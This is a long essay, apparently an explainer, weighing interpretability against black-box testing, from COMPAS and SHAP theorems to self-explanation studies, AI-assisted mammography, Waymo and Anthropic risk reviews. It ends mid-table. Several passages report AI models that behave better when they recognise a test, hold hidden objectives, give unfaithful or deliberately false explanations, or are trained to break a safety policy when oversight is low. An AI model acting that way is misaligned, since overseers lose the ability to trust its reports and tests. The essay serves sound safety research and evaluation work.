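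The other is a logistic regression that ProPublica fitted to the scores of 6,172 defendants. Its inputs were race, age band, sex, prior offences, the severity of the charge, and whether the person later reoffended. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no priors and no later offence, the regression gives an 18% chance of a medium or high score. For a black man with the same record, the chance is 26%, which is 45% higher. ProPublica's news story said that this test had "isolated the effect of race".

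According to Rudin, ProPublica built an explanation model that used race and then accused COMPAS of using it too. Rudin and colleagues tested this accusation by estimating how the score depends on age, subtracting that part, and predicting the rest with several methods. The best method's typical error was 0.506 with the defendant's race as an input and 0.520 without it. A model without race fits the scores almost as well as one with it, so the scores alone can't show which is closer to COMPAS.

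This doesn't rule out racial bias in COMPAS. The researchers had none of the 22 answers about work, education and drug use that go into the general score, and those answers may depend on race. They call their conclusion a hypothesis that only the designers of COMPAS could verify. It also rests on the same kind of evidence as ProPublica's, since both teams fitted models to the scores without seeing how COMPAS calculates them.

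ProPublica wanted to know how accurate COMPAS was and whether it treated groups differently, and its evidence on those questions is better than Rudin's criticism suggests. The error rates don't depend on an explanation model, so they remain true whatever COMPAS computes. (Rudin and colleagues answer that a rule based on age alone has similarly unequal error rates.) The regression also describes the scores correctly, given the factors it controls for. But one of those factors, later reoffending, hadn't happened yet when COMPAS scored the defendants, so the regression is better suited to checking whether similar people got similar scores than to working out COMPAS's formula.

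Rudin and colleagues also object that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age. The published regression uses three age bands, which avoids a straight line but misses differences within each band. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a reply to ProPublica, went further and concluded that ProPublica's statistics were faulty and that it had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

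Researchers can avoid much of this dispute if they can choose a model's inputs. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) invented 20,000 patients and asked three language models to estimate how well each patient's kidneys filtered blood. They assigned race at random, so it wasn't correlated with age, sex or blood values. They fitted the standard medical equation to the answers. For black patients, GPT-4's estimates were 15% higher than for otherwise identical white patients, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were 23% higher, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's were 1% higher. A 2009 equation added 16%, an adjustment medicine has since abandoned as unscientific.

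The simple equation is still a separate model, and it doesn't show whether GPT-4 had memorised the old formula or reached its estimates some other way. But it does show that stating a patient's race changed the answer. ProPublica couldn't run such an experiment because it had only real people's scores.

### Scores for each input

Many explanation methods take one prediction at a time and score how much each input influenced it. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near that case. SHAP takes the difference between this prediction and the average prediction, and divides it among the inputs. If the average predicted risk is 40% and one person's is 70%, SHAP might attribute 20 of the 30 points to age and 10 to prior offences.

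For images, such scores produce saliency maps. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Saliency maps tend to highlight edges, whatever the label. Someone who sees only the husky map might easily conclude that the network had recognised the dog's face.

Different explanation methods also often disagree about the same prediction, and a company can manipulate many of them to make its model appear harmless. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* whether better algorithms could solve these problems or whether there is a deeper obstacle.

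They start from everything the black box could be, given what a person already knows about it. This is a set of functions, such as all decision trees. Seeing the model's prediction for one case rules out the functions that would have predicted something else. An explanation is informative if it then shrinks the set in a way that matters, which they measure by how well the remaining functions can fit pure chance:

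R(F) = average of [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here F is the set of functions, x₁ to xₙ are random cases, and each σ is a coin flip worth +1 or −1. R measures how well the best-matching function in F matches the coin flips, averaged over many rounds. If every possible sequence of flips is matched by some function in F, then knowing that the black box belongs to F doesn't help a person predict its output on cases they haven't seen, so an explanation is informative only if it lowers R.

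A gradient often fails this test even when it is perfectly accurate. Take the function

f(x) = x + 0.001 × sin(10,000x)

Its value stays within 0.001 of x, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11. A person correctly told that the slope at one point is −7 still can't say what happens a small step away. The proof uses the same idea. Any smooth curve that matches the coin flips can be bent within a tiny region so that it also has the reported slope, without changing anywhere else.

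| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | functions with limited, slowly changing slopes |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| A rule that usually gives the same answer | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| A changed input that gives a different answer | all differentiable functions | functions whose output can't change quickly |

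The SHAP result is more surprising, because SHAP averages the model's output over a wide range of cases. But one person's SHAP values depend only on the overall average and the outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with that person. A deep enough tree can keep all of those fixed while producing almost any outputs for the other cases.

Günther and colleagues add to Rudin's argument that explanations must sometimes be wrong by showing that even a correct explanation can be uninformative. They suspect that a model has useful explanations for every case only if it is already simple. By Rudin's reasoning, people could then read the model itself.

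The theorems assume that a person knows very little about the model. But a real network isn't an arbitrary function, and someone who knew that it behaved smoothly near a case could learn a lot from a gradient there. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that developers guarantee that the explanation hardly changes within some region around each case. This makes sense for the tabular data their paper covers, but it isn't clear what a small region would be for text, since inserting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

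### Asking the model

People can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. The reply usually sounds sensible, so researchers have looked for ways to check it against the model's behaviour.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions about language and common sense. If a new word changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention that word. In one case, a text described an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building. Qwen2.5-72B gave a probability of almost 100% that the text left open whether the man was outdoors. With "greyish" added before "building", the model gave a 94% probability that he was outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, with no mention of "greyish".

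A model could pass a crude version of this test by repeating the whole question in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore also checked how often explanations mentioned words that had made no difference to the answer. Across 75 models, larger ones gave more faithful explanations than smaller ones in the same family.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short profiles of patients, employees and others, and asked for yes-or-no predictions with explanations. Other language models acted as observers. They predicted each model's answer for a similar profile that differed in at most two facts, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that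 the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation cuts their error rate by 30% (0.09/0.30). Explanations from the 18 models cut it by between 11% and 37%. The models' own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

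About 6% to 15% of explanations misled all five observers into making the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car could carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. However, most of the misleading explanations didn't seem to hide this kind of bias. In predictions of income, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead when the second profile had a different education level, but a change of race or sex made no difference.

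For comparison, the three-rule CORELS list would score 100%. Mayne and colleagues' standard is also weaker than Rudin's. A stand-in model that uses race can predict a black box's outputs well without describing how it works, and a language model's explanation of its own behavior could do the same.

It is unclear whether explanations will improve as models grow. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own answer would change. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, but this rise must soon slow because the rate cannot exceed 100%. Mayne and colleagues found a similar rise among small open models but no clear trend among commercial ones.

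Siegel and colleagues warn that their good results come from common-sense questions, where the reason that sounds best is usually the real one, so a model gains nothing by hiding it. A model could learn to explain itself faithfully except where people would disapprove of its reasons, and those cases matter most for safety.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions the tests themselves. A model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice, and asking for an explanation can change the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes training models to mention a detail when it changed their decision and omit it when it didn't. This might help, but Siegel and colleagues caution that a model could learn to pass such a test without becoming more faithful in general.

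### Looking inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal computation. Rudin's argument does not seem to apply to it, because researchers examine the model itself instead of imitating its outputs.

The raw material is a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to untangle the concepts mixed together in these numbers. It rewrites each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, which can hold millions. Training minimises

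reconstruction error + λ × amount of pattern activity

CORELS makes the same kind of compromise between errors and the number of rules. Researchers, or another language model, then give each pattern a name, such as "Arabic text" or "flattery", based on the texts that activate it.

A replacement model goes further, using named patterns to do the work of whole parts of the original network. Researchers can then trace how one pattern activates another between the prompt and the answer, which lets them find circuits in a finished model that was not designed to be readable.

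Autoencoders and replacement models are also separate models. They imitate the numbers inside the network instead of its final outputs, so Rudin's dilemma applies to them too, and the imitation is far from perfect. When OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through a sparse autoencoder in 2024, the model's performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built a replacement model for a small language model, and it chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. To study a particular prompt, they make up the difference with correction terms that, like the residual in Steerling-8B, correspond to no named concept.

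Still, this evidence is better than what ProPublica could get from COMPAS scores. A replacement model has to match the original at many intermediate steps, so it has fewer ways to produce the same output by a different process. More importantly, researchers can strengthen or remove a pattern in the original model and see whether the output changes as they expected. If it does, the pattern matters to that model even if its name is only roughly right, though the experiment can't rule out other influences.

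### A test with known answers

Explanations of real models are hard to check because nobody knows the correct explanation. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by studying models whose decision rules they had chosen themselves. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy. Each copy followed its own hidden decision tree, which used one to four of ten facts. For example, a model might violate the policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

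Some copies also learned to explain their true rule, some learned to give a false rule based on other facts, and some learned no explanation. An observer, again built from language models, received ten of the model's decisions and the output of one tool, then predicted the model's decisions on 90 new cases. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| What the observer had | No explanation trained | True explanation trained | False explanation trained |
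|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| … and the model's explanation | 76.4% | **81.8%** | 73.1% |
| … and gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| … and relevance patching | **79.7%** | 79.4% | **78.7%** |
| … and sparse autoencoder patterns | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| … and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When a model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked better than any internal tool. When it didn't, the best tool was relevance patching, a refined gradient method, which added about four or five points. Autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Even relevance patching failed on complicated rules, reaching 61% on rules that used four facts, against 57% for the ten decisions alone.

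Zhong and colleagues also examined why the tools differed. The gradient scores depended mostly on whether a fact was part of the hidden rule. The scores from several other tools depended mostly on which fact was being scored, so they described the input rather than the decision. Signals from the autoencoders were no better than chance at separating the facts that mattered from those that didn't.

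The success of gradients doesn't necessarily conflict with the theorems of Günther and colleagues. Zhong and colleagues took gradients of the network that had learned the decision tree, not of the tree itself. A tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it isn't informative even when the tree is shallow, but a network's output responds to small changes in its input. Under the theorems, gradients can be informative for such a function if its slopes are limited and change slowly.

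*Pando* is an artificial test on a small model, and it may be unfair to the autoencoders. They came from a public collection made for the original Gemma model, so their dictionaries may have lacked patterns that appeared only when the copies learned their new rules. But the task was easy in other ways, since the prompt labeled every relevant fact. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the observer, but after 78 experiments, accuracy was only one or two points above relevance patching.

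### Audits before release

Developers already examine models' internals to look for problems before release. When Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it found internal patterns that seemed to represent the suspicion that a scenario was fake. Suppressing them made the model misbehave more often in some tests. This suggested that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising a test, which its outputs alone wouldn't have shown so directly.

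In an earlier exercise, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using autoencoders among other methods. But those teams could also question the model and search its training data. The fourth could do neither as freely because it had no access to the weights or the data. Zhong and colleagues warn that researchers can't tell how much internal tools contributed to this kind of result unless they also measure what plain questioning would have found.

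In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) support research into models' internals because safety training and testing look only at behaviour, and a deceptive model might behave well whenever someone checks. But they think it is unclear whether current internal methods are good enough to catch the failures that behavioural tests miss. One problem they discuss is that an autoencoder can learn different patterns when researchers retrain it from another random starting point. If so, some of the patterns reflect the autoencoder rather than the model. They also list false confidence, based on partial or incorrect understanding, as a risk of the research.

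Some practitioners have reached similar conclusions. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that detectors of harmful requests worked worse with autoencoder patterns than with raw activations, and the team gave autoencoders a lower priority.

An audit can use weaker evidence than an explanation of a decision can. If a pattern named "deception" becomes active, the auditor can investigate further, and a false alarm wastes some time. But a defendant who is told why he is staying in jail needs the reason to be true. The danger in an audit is missing a problem, because a dictionary of such patterns that leaves out much of a model's computation can also leave out the part that matters, and the auditor would see nothing unusual.

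### Which objections carry over

Rudin's central objection applies fully to frontier systems. An explanation can match a model's behaviour without describing its computation, and this is as true of a language model's explanation of itself as it was of ProPublica's regression. The theorems suggest that the problem is worse for more complicated models. Methods that examine a model's internals weaken the objection where researchers can test a claim on the original network, but so far researchers can do this only for small parts of what a large model does.

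Her objection about combining information is much weaker for language models. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who doesn't know the formula can't tell how much to adjust the score for it. A language model can take the charge into account if someone includes it in the prompt. Nobody can see directly how much weight the charge receives, but an office could measure its effect by varying the charge and keeping the rest of the file the same.

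Rudin also feared clerical mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 entries, and if 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. A language model that reads the original file doesn't need the form, though it can misread the file or repeat errors in it. Rudin also worried that people must check two models instead of one, and this problem has grown. An auditor who relies on a sparse autoencoder has to trust the autoencoder, the names given to its patterns, and often the language model that proposed those names.

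After-the-fact explanations are also a poor basis for an appeal. Leonelli (2026) points out in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that someone who challenges a SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model. Rudin and colleagues describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, whom a parole board turned down after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake but couldn't prove that it had affected his score, because the formula was secret. With a frontier model, the authorities could settle that point without an explanation by running the model many times on both the original file and the corrected one and comparing the answers. But this test requires access to the model, and it would only show whether the mistake mattered, not whether the model's other reasons were good.

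Rudin's remedy, using an interpretable model instead, is harder to apply to advanced AI than her criticism of after-the-fact explanations. Leonelli accepts the criticism but objects that "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." This is true of a system that writes software or answers questions about any subject, but not of every task people give to such a system. If a court asked a frontier model to predict rearrest from a defendant's age and criminal record, the court could use a short rule instead, and nobody would have to explain the frontier model.

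## Can testing replace transparency?

Frontier models also do jobs that no short rule can do, so hospitals and companies have to decide whether to rely on systems they can't interpret. Some philosophers and doctors think it is enough for careful tests to show that a system does its job better than the alternative, which is how medicine has long judged drugs.

### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Patients take aspirin for pain and lithium for bipolar disorder because the drugs work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and psychiatrists still can't say exactly why lithium steadies patients' moods.

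London adds that medical theories about why a treatment should work have often turned out to be wrong. Cardiologists, for example, once gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. The reasoning was easy to follow, but in a large trial in the late 1980s, more patients died on some of these drugs than on a placebo. A readable model can likewise predict badly even when every line of it looks sensible.

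Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) take a similar position in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. Like Rudin, they distrust after-the-fact explanations, such as heat maps of X-rays, which doctors may read too favourably. But they would test the network thoroughly rather than replace it with a readable model, as Rudin would, and they would stop relying on explanations to justify individual decisions.

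Rudin doesn't oppose testing, so the two positions conflict only where the readable model is less accurate or doesn't exist. In Broward County, testing gave no reason to prefer COMPAS to a three-rule list. London's argument is much stronger for medical images, where rejecting a more accurate black box could mean missing tumours. London also requires makers to show that the system works for a defined task, and users to keep to that task.

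### A trial with 106,000 women

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) provides the kind of evidence London asks for. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual practice. In the other, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers.

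| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row shows the trial's main outcome, because a cancer that turns up between screenings is one that the radiologists missed or that grew quickly. The rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer such cancers with AI to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show only that AI wouldn't raise the rate by more than 20%, so the system passed narrowly. The increase in cancers found at screening was statistically significant, and the radiologists had less reading to do.

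Nobody had to understand the network to learn this. Random assignment made the two groups alike in everything except the kind of screening, so any difference between them comes from the screening or chance. A readable mammography model that displays matching pieces of tissue couldn't have supplied this information, because the display for one woman doesn't show how many cancers the system misses in others.

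The trial tested radiologists working with AI, and at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. It didn't show how the AI would perform by itself, after a software update, or on another country's scanners. If the network had relied on some quirk of the Swedish equipment, the results would have looked just as good.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses driving software that relies on large neural networks, so the case for trusting it rests mostly on results. Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers on similar roads, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

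These are the company's own calculations, but outsiders can check some of them. Quartz reported in July that the research had passed peer review, that the reinsurer Swiss Re had collaborated on part of it, and that federal authorities receive the crash data.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fortune that Waymo's software and cars keep changing, so many of those miles may have been driven by versions no longer in use. Waymo's earlier results partly address this concern. At about 170 million miles, the company had also reported 82% fewer injury crashes. The later total includes those 170 million miles, so the record over the most recent 100 million must have been about as good.

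Waymo's cars had a problem that the crash figures don't measure. On November 5, 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it on November 11, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Similar incidents in May had already led to a pause. Waymo made corrections and gradually brought the rides back from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

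Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided, so these incidents don't count as crashes. Waymo's published human benchmarks are also for surface streets, and the company only began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. Its record is strong evidence about injuries on city streets but weak evidence about how its cars handle closed freeway lanes.

A readable driving policy might have helped, because engineers who can read a rule can check which closures a correction covers. With a learned policy, they have to test the correction on more closures and hope they have picked the right ones. But if the cars failed because they didn't recognise the cones or signs, a readable policy would have received the same wrong inputs. People also found the fault by watching the cars, before anyone was injured.

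### Do people notice mistakes in a model they can read?

Supporters of readable models often assume that people will catch a model's mistakes once they can see how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The models made the same predictions, but some participants saw only the predicted price, while others also saw the formula, with the weight of each input. The formula used either two inputs or eight.

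People who saw the two-input formula were better at working out what the model would predict for a new apartment, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. For unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted them from the odd number of bathrooms. In a later experiment, a message pointing out the unusual feature largely removed the difference.

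The participants were recruited online and had little at stake, while a defence lawyer has much more reason to look for a mistake. But professional training may not be enough. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists trusted the displays of interpretability tools too much, including those of a readable additive model, and that few could correctly describe what the graphs showed.

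A readable model doesn't make its users good at catching its mistakes. For someone who handles one case after another, a simple warning that a case is unusual may help more, and it also works with a black box.

### Mistakes on the form

Rudin's best example of what readability adds concerns mistakes in the inputs, not in the model. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of COMPAS forms, which have 130 entries, contain a mistake, compared with 3% for the three entries that the CORELS list needs. This comparison probably overstates the problem with COMPAS. If its general score uses only 26 of the questions, as the company's documentation indicates, about 23% of forms would have a mistake in an answer that affects the score, which is still a lot. Rudin notes that people have called such errors a form of procedural unfairness, because a typo can lead to different decisions for two identical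 defendants.

Most of this advantage comes from the list being short, so a secret formula with three inputs would share it. Being able to read the rules matters once a mistake has happened. Suppose a 22-year-old man has one prior offence and a clerk enters two. The list now predicts a new offence, because its second rule covers people his age with two or three priors. His lawyer can see which rule applied, compare it with his record and show that the right prediction is "no". With COMPAS, he would be in the same position as Glenn Rodríguez, who found a mistake but couldn't prove that it mattered.

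Performance tests don't help this man. The 66% accuracy of COMPAS in Broward County was measured on the scores defendants actually received, so it presumably already includes the effect of typing errors. The figure can be correct even if nobody knows which defendants those errors harmed.

### Repairing the data

The largest benefit Rudin describes came while she was building a model for her work on New York's power grid. She began with a black box, which she told AIhub was "a disaster" because the repairs it led her to suggest made no sense. The power engineers could help her correct the data only when she switched to simple models.

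On any one version of the data, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The corrections improved accuracy by much more, and the most accurate models in the end were short ones that used inputs the team worked out along the way.

This is Rudin's own account of one project, and it doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the corrected data. A black box trained on the corrected records might also have improved. But the engineers first had to find the errors, which they could do because they knew the grid and could read the model. People in the apartment experiments had no such expertise and couldn't change the model, which may be why the two findings differ.

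Researchers can also look for faults in a model they can't read, if they check more than its average accuracy. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on the records of a large stroke trial and planted one fault in each of 24 copies. Some copies, for example, underestimated the risk for a subgroup of 6 to 13% of patients, so that a predicted risk of 50% became 27%. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could only submit invented patients and look at the predictions.

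Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits, typically in about 15 minutes. A script written for these kinds of fault found all 24. Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports that a program could check failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, but 15% of all checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model.

This is good news for testing, at least where a model has a short list of named inputs. These models had 25, which an auditor can vary one or two at a time, whereas the input to a language model can be any text. As with recidivism, Liu and Yang's readable models were as accurate as their neural networks, with AUCs of 0.79 for all eight models. A hospital with these data could have chosen a model whose odd steps show up on a graph, and it would have needed much less investigation to find them.

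### When is testing enough?

A test record is a good reason to trust a black box if the task stays the same, somebody can measure the outcome, and there are many independent trials.

| | Does the task stay the same? | Can people measure the outcome? | Are there many independent trials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography with AI | until the software or scanners change | yes, within about two years | yes, one for each woman |
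| Robotaxis | on familiar streets | yes for crashes, less so for near misses | yes for injuries, barely for deaths |
| Recidivism scores | it drifts as laws and policing change | partly, because the labels are noisy and people in jail have few chances to reoffend | yes |
| General-purpose agents | no | often not | many runs, but all copies share the same faults |

The number of trials matters most for rare disasters. A system with a failure rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of thumb that, after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

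The death rate on American roads is a little over one per 100 million miles. To show that its own rate is below one per 100 million, a robotaxi company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death. Waymo's total through June was slightly less, at 270 million miles. That is more than enough to assess injury rates, because injuries are much more common than deaths.

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a catastrophe. Its catastrophe rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If customers then gave it ten million tasks, it could cause up to 3,000 catastrophes.

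Even this calculation overstates what testing can show, because it assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the real ones. A general-purpose agent gets new tools and new kinds of work every few months, and some users try to make it misbehave. If a certain phrase on a web page sets off a dangerous fault, 10,000 tests without that phrase can't reveal the fault, which every copy of the agent shares.

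The drug comparison also fails because a language model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a pill works the same inside a clinical trial as outside it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked for this in its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, using tools that examine a model's internals. A judging model classified 43% of the transcripts as cases where Mythos had treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a real choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If Mythos behaves better when it suspects a test, the audits make it look safer than it is.

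Developers supplement fixed tests with other checks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also describes monitoring during training and use, simulations of real use, and audits in which people try hard to provoke bad behaviour. These make the sample more realistic, but a failure still has to happen before anyone can count it. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, hopes to avoid this by estimating the probability of a catastrophic failure from the structure of the trained network. Winer explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that such an estimate wouldn't need even one example of the failure. The method is still a research goal, and it would bring back a kind of transparency, with the network's structure analysed mathematically rather than read by a person.

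### How far do current tests support a claim of safety?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risks from the company's own models, including misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Its case on misalignment rests on a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. Experience with earlier models provides part of the support. Anthropic lists weak points in the argument, including that a model's behaviour might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

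METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

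The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' distinction matters for the drug analogy because a drug trial supports the claim that a drug is safe at the dose people take. Jurkovic and colleagues accepted something more like "this dose is too small to do much harm", which gives little reassurance about the next dose if it will be larger.

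Other METR reviews follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Other evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded METR that the model wasn't capable of such work. By November, METR still judged the risk low but thought newer models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

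Arguing that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited requires tests that models can fail, and these are running out. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to measure further progress. METR (2026) had the same difficulty in June with Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the August assessment. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't run research projects lasting several weeks by itself, but it based this partly on the trend from earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

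## What could a law demand of developers?

METR could review Anthropic's safety evidence because Anthropic agreed. A law can require developers to provide evidence whether or not they want to, and Rudin has proposed two such laws about interpretability. She had risk scores in mind, and the proposals work differently for other kinds of AI.

### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin's stronger proposal is that, for certain high-stakes decisions, "no black box should be deployed" if an interpretable model exists "with the same level of performance". The weaker one would let an organisation introduce a black box as long as it reported how accurate interpretable methods are.

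Rudin writes that the stronger proposal would make organisations responsible for producing black boxes only when no transparent model exists for the task. Taken literally, this would require a company to prove that no readable model of any kind would do as well, which nobody can do. CORELS can prove that no better list of rules exists, but only for one training set and one choice of conditions. In practice, an outsider would probably have to produce a readable model that does as well. Rudin also compares selling a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists to false advertising. In a dispute about that, the accuser would normally have to show that such a model exists.

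The outsider would need data to do this. Researchers could compare CORELS with COMPAS because ProPublica had gathered the Broward County records. A university that wanted to challenge a mammography network would need many thousands of images and records of which women later had cancer.

The weaker proposal leaves the comparison to the company, which has the data but also a reason to do it badly. On the prisoner data, CART, a standard method for growing decision trees, did little better than guessing on some rare outcomes that SLIM, a points system, predicted fairly well. A company that tried only CART could truthfully report that an interpretable method had failed. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to make companies careful, but this works only if critics can repeat the comparison. Both proposals therefore depend on giving someone outside the company access to the data.

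### A defendant, a mammogram and a benefit claim

The stronger proposal would very likely forbid a court from using a general-purpose language model to rate each defendant's risk from age, sex and criminal record. The three-rule list matched COMPAS in Broward County, and language models given descriptions of defendants there did slightly worse than COMPAS. A challenger could therefore offer the rule list as the rival model. The developer could still sell the language model for all other uses.

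The developer's best defence would be to use different inputs. In one small study, GPT-5 predicted rearrest from parole transcripts better than a statistical model did from recorded facts. A rule that uses only age, sex and prior offences can't process a transcript, so a fair comparison would be with a short rule applied to answers that a language model extracts from the transcript. The law would have to specify whether this hybrid, which hasn't been tested for rearrest, counts as interpretable.

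For a network that reads mammograms, the result would depend on the measured gap in accuracy between it and a readable network. In the AI group of the Swedish trial, screening found 80.5% of cancers, and the remaining 19.5% amounted to 1.55 per 1,000 women. The total was therefore about eight cancers per 1,000 women, so each percentage point in the share found represents about eight cancers per 100,000 women screened. A readable network that was three points worse would miss about 24 more cancers per 100,000 women, and few people would call the two networks equal. One that was half a point worse would miss about four more, and some people might accept that in return for seeing which tissue raised the score.

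The Swedish trial compared screening with and without AI, so it can't show how large this gap is. Researchers could start by running both networks on stored mammograms from women whose later health is known. Even a large trial comparing a black box with a readable network might leave as much uncertainty as the Swedish one did. It would then prove neither that the black box was better nor that the readable network was as good, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose.

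An agent that handles benefit claims might read the application, ask for missing documents, decide whether to pay, look for signs of fraud and write to the claimant. There is no agreed readable model for this whole job, so the stronger proposal would have nothing to compare the agent with. A company could comply with the weaker one by reporting that it knew of no interpretable method. This changes if the law treats the job as several decisions:

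| Part of the job | Possible readable rival | Could the stronger proposal apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Applying income and savings limits | the legal conditions, written as a short program | yes |
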